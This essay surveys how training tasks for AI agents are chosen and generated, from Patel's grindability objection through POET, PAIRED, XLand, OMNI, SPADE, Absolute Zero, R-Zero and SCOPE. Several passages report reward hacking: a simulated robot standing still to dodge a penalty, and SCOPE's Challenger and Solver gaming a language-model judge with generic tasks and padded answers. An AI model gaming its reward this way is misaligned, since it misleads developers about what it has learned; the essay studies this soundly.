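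This resembles the trainable version of Chollet's definition, except that learning doesn't need a separate reward. An agent has to learn how an unfamiliar 50,000-line program works before it can fix anything in it, so rewarding the repair also rewards learning quickly. Developers report some improvement outside the tasks they trained on, such as better mathematics after MiMo-V2-Flash was trained on programming.

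The argument holds only if training keeps working as tasks get longer. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the optimistic case for RLVR depends entirely on whether reinforcement learning can handle ever harder tasks. This is hard with GRPO, because the model learns nothing from attempting a month-long task unless it sometimes succeeds.

### Choosing and building the collection

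Developers have to decide which tasks to include in the collection. When OpenAI launched Universe, it wrote that AI systems must train on "the full range of tasks we expect them to solve". If that is right, training on a million programming tasks does little to prepare a model for nursing or diplomacy, and developers will have to keep adding fields until nothing important is missing. The current bet is attractive because, if it succeeds, developers can avoid this work. But the collections have grown fastest in fields where existing records were easy to turn into tests, and all 807,693 environments in *SWE-Universe* are about software.

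Building the tasks used to be the bigger difficulty. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a model for operating graphical software, explains that writing checkable tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the starting state and the verifier all have to agree. At a minimum, the verifier must give 0 to the untouched starting state and 1 to a correctly finished one. Models can now do much of this work. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), each of four automatic methods used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or fewer than 30,000 tokens per environment.

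Environments that are built cheaply may be unsound or too similar to one another. An audit in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) passed only 35.8%, 10.1% and 3.3% of the environments in three collections, mostly because of weak verifiers. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that used the same model, training procedure and number of demonstrations (1,000) each time. The model completed 12.83% of a set of office tasks when the training environments each involved a single online service, and 33.33% when they combined several. Another thousand single-service tasks might have added very little. Developers can't count the different things a model can learn from a set of environments as easily as they can count the environments.

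The cost of building tasks is now a weak objection, and it will probably get weaker. Choosing which tasks to use is still the old problem of $D$, which cheaper tasks don't solve.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel's main objection starts with the question of why models had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming, although it is easy to check whether, for example, an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop. He mentions that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data and that video fills models' contexts quickly, but he thinks people underrate a third cause, which he calls "grindability". A developer can have a thousand agents try to repair identical copies of a faulty program, but can't have them practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

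GRPO depends on these identical copies. If eight agents use the real website and the item sells out after the third purchase, five will fail no matter what they did, and the algorithm will still lower the probability of their actions.

For ordinary software, the remedy is to train on copies of the websites. OpenAI did a simple version of this in 2016, when it trained agents on recorded travel sites because using live ones would have meant booking lots of real flights. In June 2026, Patel considered such copying too laborious, but expected computer use to improve quickly once models could write accurate copies themselves. That has begun to happen. *WebAnything* (2026) describes local versions of websites that reset before each attempt, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi both train on imitation software.

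Patel thinks many other skills have no such remedy. He asks how anyone would train a model to build a company, win court cases, trade profitably or help a candidate win an election. The attempts have to take place in the real world, and the results may take months or years. Nobody can restart an election and change one decision to find out whether it mattered. His example is Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign in Texas, which could not be run eight times to produce a group of eight attempts.

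Chance makes this worse. Suppose one campaign strategy wins 55% of elections and another wins 50%. That difference would matter to any candidate, but it would take about 800 elections with each strategy, or 1,600 in total, to distinguish it clearly from luck. A model can make 1,600 attempts at a software task in an afternoon, but few countries have held that many comparable elections.

Some of these fields allow partial repetition. A developer can replay last year's share prices repeatedly, but the recorded prices won't respond to the agent's trades, and no rival will notice a successful strategy and copy it. *AgentMercury*'s simulated companies let a model practise investigating business problems many times, but it can't learn from them whether customers would buy a product that does not exist yet, because nobody knew the answer when the simulation was written.

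Defenders of the bet can reply that people don't practise this way either. Johnson entered the Senate race with general skills and experience of smaller races, not a thousand earlier Senate campaigns, and learned the rest as he went. Optimists expect a broadly trained model to do the same. Patel accepts that this is an open empirical question, but he doubts that models will manage it because of a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when people use it with long ones. If practice doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, it is unlikely to carry over from office tasks to founding a company. This is thin evidence, as Patel half admits. Amodei was explaining why models handle long inputs badly, which may have technical causes unrelated, or nearly so, to planning or judgement.

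The bet could therefore still succeed despite this objection. But present training methods need more direct practice than politics, law and business can provide, so success there would depend almost entirely on skill transferring from other fields.

### Learning from deployment

Patel would get the missing experience from the work that models already do for users. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a developer's computing power goes to running models for users, and says almost none of it improves the model. Yet a model could learn during this work how a particular organisation operates and what mistakes it tends to make there. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but never allowed to take an internship.

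The simplest way to learn from a session would be to train the model to predict its transcript. Patel rejects this because people don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened. He prefers on-policy self-distillation, in which one copy of the model, the teacher, sees the record of the session, $c$, and another copy, the student, does not. The student attempts a task $x$ and produces tokens $y_1,y_2,\dots$, and training reduces the difference between the two copies' predictions at each token:

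$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t d\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose the model learns during a session that the finance department rejects any invoice without a project number. It then gives "look up the project number" a probability of 0.95 as the next action when the session is in its context, but only 0.05 when it isn't. Training moves the 0.05 toward 0.95 and leaves most of the model's other behaviour unchanged.

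Self-distillation needs no verifier, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. But it can pass on only what the teacher has worked out. If a model helps run a losing election campaign and wrongly concludes that the advertisements started too late, self-distillation will train that conclusion into the model as readily as a correct one. Patel suggests that by the end of 2027 a user might give a week of the model's work a thumbs up before the model learns from it. That would filter out obvious failures, but a user can easily approve work that turns out badly a year later.

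Defenders of the present approach reply that none of this is necessary if contexts become long enough. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could keep a record of those six months in its context, it would have the experience without any change to its parameters.

Patel answers that contexts take far too much memory. One version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so a recording of 1,000 working hours, roughly six months, would need about 320 terabytes for a single user. Written records would be much smaller, and engineers keep reducing the memory needed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only an eighth as much lasting storage for its context as the previous version. Models can also keep notes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner leave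 written advice for the next. That is a good argument about skills, but much of what a new employee learns in six months is where things are and who has to approve them, which notes record well. Long contexts may therefore be enough for a model to fit into an office but not to become a much better lawyer.

Learning in the parameters takes up no extra memory, but gradient descent needs a great deal of data. Cursor's model for suggesting code edits learns from its users, but Patel points out that it draws on more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits people accept. One user produces only a tiny fraction of that much data in a week.

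Employees and outside partners who use DeepSeek's models can send back records of their work. DeepSeek turns some of the failures into tasks for the next round of training, using imitation versions of the tools involved. Deployment thus adds tasks to $D$, and the model can attempt each one thousands of times. According to Interconnects, frequent releases should feel like continual learning, although a model that is replaced every few weeks still doesn't learn from its own experience as a person does.

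Patel's most speculative suggestion, which he calls "dreaming", is that after a week in a company, the model would itself write a simulation of what it had seen and practise there at length before going back to work. He cites EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a human beginner at an Atari game after two hours of play, partly because it rehearsed dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. But a company is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that language models used to simulate an environment often invent facts, contradict themselves and lose track of what has changed. A model that practised in such a simulation might learn to handle these errors rather than the company's real work.

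## Simulated worlds that generate their own tasks

Some researchers want to automate the search for harder tasks by having the training process produce its own tasks and keep adjusting them as the learner improves. The task distribution $D$ in the formula for $J$ would then change throughout training, and people would design only the procedure that changes it.

### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, took the idea from small children, who set themselves little challenges and lose interest once they succeed. His program keeps a list of tasks that it can already solve. It searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem solver, and accepts the pair only if it can demonstrate three things:

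1. The old solver cannot solve the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still solve every task on the list.

The program then adds the task to the list and starts again. It tries simple pairs first, so it adds whichever new task is quickest to invent, solve and check. The new task may be an old one with a tighter limit on time or memory, in which case the program improves a skill it already has.

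Schmidhuber argues that searching for a problem and its solution together can be much easier than searching for a solution alone, because the program is free to pick an easy problem. But the program could also spend a long time adding arbitrary tasks, such as answering 7301 when it sees one picture and 2264 when it sees another, since these meet all three conditions. Schmidhuber expects it to run short of storage eventually, after which it has to find solutions that reuse the same code for several tasks. That favours general methods, though not necessarily useful ones. He acknowledges that practice on self-made tasks may not help with a task from outside, and may even slow the search for its solution.

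### AI-generating algorithms

Clune made task generation one of three parts of an "AI-generating algorithm", a program that would produce general AI with as little human design as possible. One part searches for network architectures, another learns the learning rule, and the third generates the environments. Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three. The parts match Marblestone's three ingredients fairly closely, with environments in place of the training signal.

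He expects such a program to use enormous amounts of simulated experience, as evolution did, but to produce agents that can learn from very little. An agent might learn to recognise a new disease from a handful of cases. In 2019 he thought this approach somewhat more likely than hand-built AI to produce general intelligence first, but he was very unsure, partly because nobody knew how much computing power it would take.

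A system can generate environments to prepare an agent for a target task that people have chosen, or it can generate them without a target. Clune describes an experiment with a target, in which one network learned to generate images for training a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real digits, although the images looked like nothing a person would recognise. A good training task can therefore look very different from the task it prepares for. But the generator could learn to make such images only because the researchers kept testing the second network on real digits. Without a target, researchers have no such test, and Clune says that how to reward the generator is a "wide open question".

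### POET

Clune and his colleagues had already tried a partial answer. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains neural networks to cross them. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. POET works as follows:

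1. It starts with flat ground and a network with random parameters.
2. From time to time it copies courses on which the robot already scores at least 200 and changes them at random, for example by making the stumps taller or the gaps wider.
3. It tests the new courses and throws away those that are too hard (a score below 50) or too easy (above 300). It gives priority to courses unlike any it has produced before.
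4. It trains each network on its own course.
5. It regularly tries every network on the other courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident network, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET keeps only a limited number of courses active, 20 in the main experiments, and retires the oldest to make room.

The researchers then took five courses that POET had solved and trained new networks directly on each one with the same learning algorithm. The best scores from five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. On a course with wide gaps, for instance, the reward was deceptive in the way Clune warned about. The robot avoided the penalty for falling by walking to the first gap and standing still until time ran out.

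A hand-made curriculum did better. It started the robot on flat ground and made the obstacles slightly larger each time the robot succeeded, until they matched the target course. Robots trained this way often solved the easiest of three classes of course but failed at the two harder ones.

POET's success seems to have depended on the transfers between courses. In one run, a network on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and showed no real improvement when the researchers trained it further without transfers. When Wang and colleagues switched off all transfers, POET solved none of the hardest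 courses.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The researchers chose the test courses from those POET had already solved, and POET cannot be directed at a course chosen in advance. They also gave the curriculum only as much training as POET used on the chain of courses that led to its success, not counting the training on POET's other branches. The experiments are good evidence that detours can make a hard task learnable, but much weaker evidence that POET is an efficient way to learn any particular task.

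### Running out of obstacle courses

POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the roughness of the ground. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) reports that POET had nearly stopped finding new challenges after about 20,000 rounds. In the new version, a small neural network set the height of the ground at each point, and the network could grow more complicated over time. This version was still producing and solving new courses at a fairly steady rate after 60,000 rounds.

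The richer landscapes needed a new measure of novelty, since the old one compared stump heights and gap widths directly. Wang and colleagues had every network try each course and ranked the results. A course counts as novel if its ranking is unusual. A robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it comes first where the stumps are high, so the stumps must pose a different kind of problem. This measure works with any sort of task. On the old courses it produced as much variety as the hand-made measure but took about 82% more computation.

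The landscapes were still all obstacle courses for one robot, and Wang and colleagues expect even this version to run out of possibilities. The networks also tended to specialise in particular kinds of course, so a successful run produced a collection of specialists rather than one agent that could do everything.

### Regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one robot and one scoring system. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced them with a quantity that a generator can learn to maximise. Their method, PAIRED, trains a generator of levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. Both agents make several attempts at each level $\theta$, and the generator's reward is the estimated regret:

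$$\text{regret}(\theta)\approx\max_i U_\theta(A_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}U_\theta(P_j)$$

Here $U_\theta(A_i)$ is the antagonist's score on its $i$th attempt and $U_\theta(P_j)$ is the protagonist's score on its $j$th. The antagonist's best score indicates what is possible on the level, and the protagonist's average score indicates how well it performs so far.

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
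|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A generator rewarded only for making the protagonist fail would soon produce mazes with no exit. If the reward is regret instead, a maze with no exit earns nothing because the antagonist fails too. As the protagonist catches up with the antagonist on the third level, regret there shrinks, and the generator has to produce different levels to keep earning reward.

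The estimate fails in two ways. A level that is possible but too hard for both agents scores the same as an impossible one, so the antagonist's ability limits how difficult the generator's levels can usefully be. The estimate can also be high when success depends only on luck. Suppose a coin toss decides each attempt at a level, so neither agent can learn to do better. If the antagonist gets four attempts, it wins at least one with probability 15/16, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The expected regret is about 0.44, nearly as high as for the learnable level.

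### XLand and AdA

DeepMind applied automatic task selection on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its software, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds with varying terrain, objects, other players and goals. One goal might be to put a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid, and another to keep an opponent in sight while staying hidden. The training process picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. Unlike in POET, a single network was trained on all the tasks, and it played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

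The researchers kept some games out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned at least some reward in every test game that a person could solve. That is a low standard, but the agent had never practiced these games.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a larger version of XLand. In this version, objects could turn into other objects when they touched, and the agent often had to work out the rules by experiment. AdA had several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted from one attempt to the next, so training rewarded it for learning quickly. On unfamiliar test tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as human players, even though its parameters stayed fixed. AdA is a working example of the trainable version of Chollet's definition, with a huge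 $D$.

Even so, this $D$ contains only moving around and handling simple objects. No task in XLand requires an agent to read, for example. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) object that POET and XLand vary tasks within one family of worlds and do not test whether skill carries over to fundamentally different ones.

### Worlds without a fixed set of parts

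Clune's suggested remedy was an encoding that can express any possible learning environment. Computer code is the obvious candidate, since a program can describe any world that a computer can simulate. Another candidate is a neural network that has learned to imitate the world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes. According to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Güzel and colleagues (2025) used a curriculum to select among experiences generated by such a network.

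Designers of a learned simulator don't have to list the possible obstacles, but an agent that practises in one may learn the simulator's errors. The simulated companies that Patel proposes carry the same risk. The generated scenes also come without a reward, so designers need a separate way to judge whether the agent succeeded.

Code has the opposite problem, because it can express far too much. A program could define a world in which red doors open only on prime-numbered steps and every fifth key is poisonous. Mastering that world could be exactly as hard for an agent as learning to read an X-ray, and could give the generator the same regret score. POET's limits and regret can't distinguish between the two tasks because they measure only difficulty, not relevance.

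Clune raised this problem himself. He suggested limiting the generator to worlds with realistic physics, or letting it use real photographs, textbook problems and videos of people doing things from the internet. He also considered that the result might be an alien intelligence that people could not talk to, and replied that a truly general intelligence could learn to communicate. That is probably right, but it assumes that training on irrelevant worlds would produce general intelligence.

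### What makes a task interesting

Even when every task is relevant, a generator that selects tasks only by the agent's learning progress can keep producing minor variations of the same one. An agent that has learned to collect one log can learn to collect two, then three, and make measurable progress each time, so the generator may never move on to building a house.

Clune proposed a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A new environment is useful if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than untrained agents do, and if they still have something to learn there. The first condition would exclude worlds that have nothing in common with the others. Checking it takes a lot of compute, though, because each candidate world requires training a second agent from scratch for comparison. The log-collecting tasks might also pass the test, because an agent that can collect two logs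 will learn to collect three much faster than an untrained agent.

Momennejad and Raileanu would count something as interesting if it expands what an agent can build from its basic operations, such as comparing, retrieving and checking. A task that requires a new operation, or a new way of combining old ones, does this far more than a third log, which adds nothing. To use this as a reward, a developer would need a reliable way to identify those operations inside a network during training.

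Clune's group later used a language model to make this judgement. In *OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, a language model receives a list of the tasks the agent can already do well and selects which of the remaining ones would be interesting to learn next. The agent then practises the selected tasks on which it is making progress. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by progress alone. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, 2024), language models also invent the tasks, writing each environment and its test of success as code. Another call to a language model compares each proposed task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it seems dull.

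OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", explicitly relies on human judgments of what is interesting. This is sensible for an agent that knows less than people do. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text about what people found worth learning and in what order, so they can readily identify collecting a third log as boring and a task about prime-numbered doors as pointless.

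Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting helps less when a system is supposed to go beyond human knowledge. As Liu and colleagues point out, the judge in OMNI-EPIC is frozen, so its standards don't change as the agent learns. A judge trained on every mathematics book written before 1800 might well have rejected a geometry in which parallel lines behave differently from Euclid's. A generator trained to score well with a fixed judge may also learn to make trivial tasks sound exciting. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC therefore solve the practical problem of choosing the next few thousand tasks, but leave open what would make a task interesting for a system that had surpassed the judge.

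### Worlds written by the learner

In SPADE, by Liu and colleagues, one language model both writes small worlds as Python programs and learns to act in them, with no judge of interest. Language models had set each other questions before, but SPADE generates whole environments that respond to each action. For every world, the model also writes a hint that must not give away the answer. It then attempts the world with and without the hint, and the regret is how much the hint raises its average reward. In one puzzle about audio settings, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. A world is too easy if the model succeeds without the hint, and probably too hard if even the hint does not help.

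In practice, only 40% of the designer's reward comes from regret. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the model wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts, which is the rule POET used earlier, with different limits.

The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 50.2 on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles before this training. Liu and colleagues compare several ways of supplying it with worlds:

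| Source of worlds | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Fixed set of environments built by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without memory of earlier worlds | 53.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |

At least for the SPADE variants and the GPT-5.5 set, the scores are each training run's best results on these same tests, which inflates them somewhat. Scores rose by 6 to 18 points on the puzzles most like the generated games, but by about 1 point on competition mathematics. Still, a system that adapted its worlds to the learner did clearly better than a fixed set from a stronger model.

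The variety of the worlds depends heavily on the human documents. Before writing a world, the model reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 texts on mathematics and science. Without these texts, it produced an estimated 4 distinct worlds in every 100, compared with 68 with them. At one point it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues also cite Ivison (2026), who found that rewarding a generator directly for variety worked only temporarily, because the generator learned to exploit the measure. Outside texts delayed the collapse in variety the longest.

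SPADE therefore also relies on people, though for subject matter and not for opinions. People also chose the six kinds of skill that its games exercise, and a version restricted to two kinds reached only 53.7. The model cannot write a world more complicated than it can express in code. These limits are looser than a list of stump heights, but they still affect which tasks enter $D$.

### Whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness

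*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) argues that no fixed collection of data or tasks will be enough in the long run. It defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. They are novel if, however much the observer knows at a given moment, later products become harder to predict. They are learnable if studying more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. A machine that prints the same theorem every day produces nothing novel, and one that prints random letters produces nothing learnable. Epiplexity excludes repetition and noise in much the same way.

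On their account, a superhuman system has to keep discovering things that nobody knows. Existing human data cannot contain those discoveries, so the system has to keep generating new material and learning from it. The argument is persuasive about discovery, since a system that could not produce anything both new and understandable would hardly count as superhuman at science.

It gives a developer less guidance about general competence. Clune points out that an open-ended algorithm could go on inventing new kinds of music for ever without becoming intelligent in any other way. He also allows that a program could produce a generally intelligent agent without being open-ended, if it generated environments only until one of its agents passed a fixed test of general intelligence. A system that composes music could meet Hughes and colleagues' two conditions as readily as one that does science,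 so the developer still has to choose between them, as with epiplexity.

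## Language models that set their own problems

SPADE is one of several recent systems in which a language model writes its own training tasks. In each system's training loop, a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and some procedure decides which attempts succeeded. The success rate also indicates how hard the task was, so the same attempts can be used to reward both the solver and the proposer. PowerPlay had similar parts but had to search for its tasks from scratch, whereas a language model trained on millions of human exercises can usually write a plausible new one straight away.

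### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for wanting such a loop. Good problems written by people are scarce, and a system that had surpassed people might learn little from problems they could set.

In their system, one model plays both roles. Every task involves a short Python program, an input and an output. Suppose the program removes repeated numbers from a list and adds up the rest, so that the input 3, 3, 5 gives 8. The model can face three kinds of task:

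- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so a list containing only 8 would do.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Its program must also work on inputs that it has not seen.

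For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program and supplies the output. The system discards programs that crash, use packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs on two runs.

The correct answer therefore doesn't depend on what the model believes. The proposer can even set problems that it can't solve, because writing ten lines of code that shuffle and multiply some numbers is much easier than working out the result by hand.

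If the solver succeeds on a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once, 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times, and zero for one that it never gets right. The reward is highest for a single success, but a proposer that aims for very rare successes will usually get none. Zhao and colleagues are therefore roughly right to describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver's true chance of success is $s$, the expected reward over eight attempts is $(1-s)-(1-s)^8$. This is highest, at 0.65, when $s$ is about 26%, and is only 0.07 when $s$ is 1%. With 64 attempts, the best value of $s$ would drop to about 6%.

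The researchers started the loop with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. They tested the method mainly on versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the models in this table have 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Problems chosen by people | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
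| Qwen2.5 | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 (coding) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coder version beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points on average. Its 0.3-point lead in coding is too small to mean much, and three of the four models trained on human-chosen mathematics problems did better at mathematics. Surprisingly, practicing only on code raised its mathematics score by 15.2 points.

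By comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on human coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. That average overstates the contrast, because four of the six started from an instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the same coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2. But the instruction-trained version's score suggests that ordinary further training can bring out a good deal of mathematical ability in these models.

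Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-chosen problems. The gains depended heavily on the starting model, which had already been pretrained on human text and code despite the "zero" in the method's name.

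### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

A Python interpreter can check only tasks written as code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not require tasks to take that form. It uses two models that start as copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The two take turns training with GRPO, and each stays frozen while the other learns (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct.

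The Challenger's reward depends on the share $m$ of attempts that give the most common answer. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the same scheme and gives the main part of the reward as

$$1-2\left|m-\tfrac12\right|$$

The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. A separate penalty discourages questions that are worded like others in the same batch.

The reward favours questions on which the Solver is unsure, but the official answers to those questions are the least reliable. Suppose that the Solver answers a question nine times, with a 60% chance of being right each time, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The majority answer is then right about 73% of the time. If the Solver's chance of being right is only 40%, the majority answer is wrong about 73% of the time, and training will usually reinforce the mistake. (If its wrong answers vary, the right answer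 may still win the vote.) Absolute Zero doesn't have this problem, because its interpreter is as reliable for hard programs as for easy ones.

R-Zero nevertheless improved several models. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. Their project page lists general reasoning gains after three rounds of 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 for the smaller OctoThinker-3B.

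Later researchers adjusted the scheme. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system, based on R-Zero's code, that alternates five steps of Challenger training with ten of Solver training. The Solver's score dropped sharply whenever it received new questions, so the Challenger was at least finding questions that the Solver couldn't yet answer reliably. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the Solver disagree.

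### Games, documents and rubrics

*SPIRAL* (2025) describes another way to train a language model without an answer key. The model plays zero-sum text games against itself. The rules determine who wins, and the opponent improves along with the player, as in AlphaZero. But people wrote and maintain the games, so they still decide what the model practises.

Liu and colleagues name SPIRAL and another system, SPICE, as the closest predecessors of SPADE. In SPICE, the proposer writes questions based on documents, and a program checks the solver's answers against a reference answer. Liu and colleagues explain that a model that sets its own problems without outside material is limited to what it has already learned and tends to amplify its errors. A document can supply facts the model hasn't learned.

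Most of these systems need answers that a program can check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop to open-ended writing, such as long answers, summaries and plans. Its Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it. The Solver doesn't see the article and has to search for what it needs. A third, frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge. It uses the article to write a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a good answer should meet. If the article is about a bridge collapse, for example, one criterion might be that the answer identifies the design fault. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the share met is the main part of the Solver's reward.

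The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's average score is 0.5, as in R-Zero. The Solver then trains only on tasks where its average score was between 0.2 and 0.8.

Kwan and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds, each with 20 steps for the Challenger and 20 for the Solver. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 prompts chosen by people, with rubrics from stronger models. These are the average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks:

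| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Human-chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

SCOPE did better than training on human-chosen prompts for two of the three models. In creative writing it did better for all three, while training on the human-chosen prompts left two of the models worse than before training. SCOPE also raised scores on short factual questions by 7.8 to 13.8 points, although the models had trained only on open-ended tasks. The models learned, among other things, how to search, which helps with both kinds of question. Another language model graded the open-ended benchmarks, so the reliability of those gains depends on its judgement.

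Both trained roles learned to exploit the judge. Without checks on the tasks, the Challenger wrote generic ones unrelated to the article. The Solver's answers kept getting longer when there was no length penalty, because the judge tended to score longer answers higher. Kwan and colleagues found that the judge was better at applying rubrics than at writing good ones. *J-Zero* (2026) also describes a loop with a Challenger, a Solver and a judge.

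SPADE goes back to automatic checking. Besides the puzzle worlds, Liu and colleagues had the model write imitation office tools backed by a small database, along with several user requests that arrive one at a time. The largest model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use that closely resembles these environments, and 3.6 points on τ²-bench, which resembles them less.

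The systems with published figures compare roughly as follows. The scores come from different tests, so a larger gain doesn't show that a method is better.

| System | Parameters (billions) | Average gain | How long improvement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 3, 7, 14 | 5.7, 10.2, 13.2 | Past 200 steps for the two larger models |
| R-Zero | 3, 8 | 3.65, 3.81 (general reasoning) | Gains measured after three rounds |
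| SCOPE | 7, 8, 7 | 10.4, 5.4, 7.8 | All three rounds, least in the third |
| SPADE (games) | 4, 8, 30 | 5.2, 5.7, 8.1 | Strongest late in 400 steps (largest model) |

### Why improvement levels off

Three rounds or 400 steps is a short time for a method meant to keep improving a system indefinitely. Researchers have found several reasons why the gains shrink, and the clearest is that models train on their own wrong answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that repeatedly trained on answers they had generated and selected themselves. The score of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and the score of one with 7 billion rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds barely improved the models or made them worse. The researchers attribute this to errors that build up in the models'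 own answers. The experiment had no proposer, so it doesn't show how quickly R-Zero would level off, but R-Zero's majority answers carry the same risk.

The tasks can also become too similar. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. The most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, had the equivalent of only about 12 and 11 kinds. When the researchers drew on a whole collection of human examples for the prompts, the figure rose to 29, more than the 20 in the collection itself. SPADE's worlds likewise became nearly identical without human documents. Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and asks for something different, but that can't supply a subject the model would never think of.

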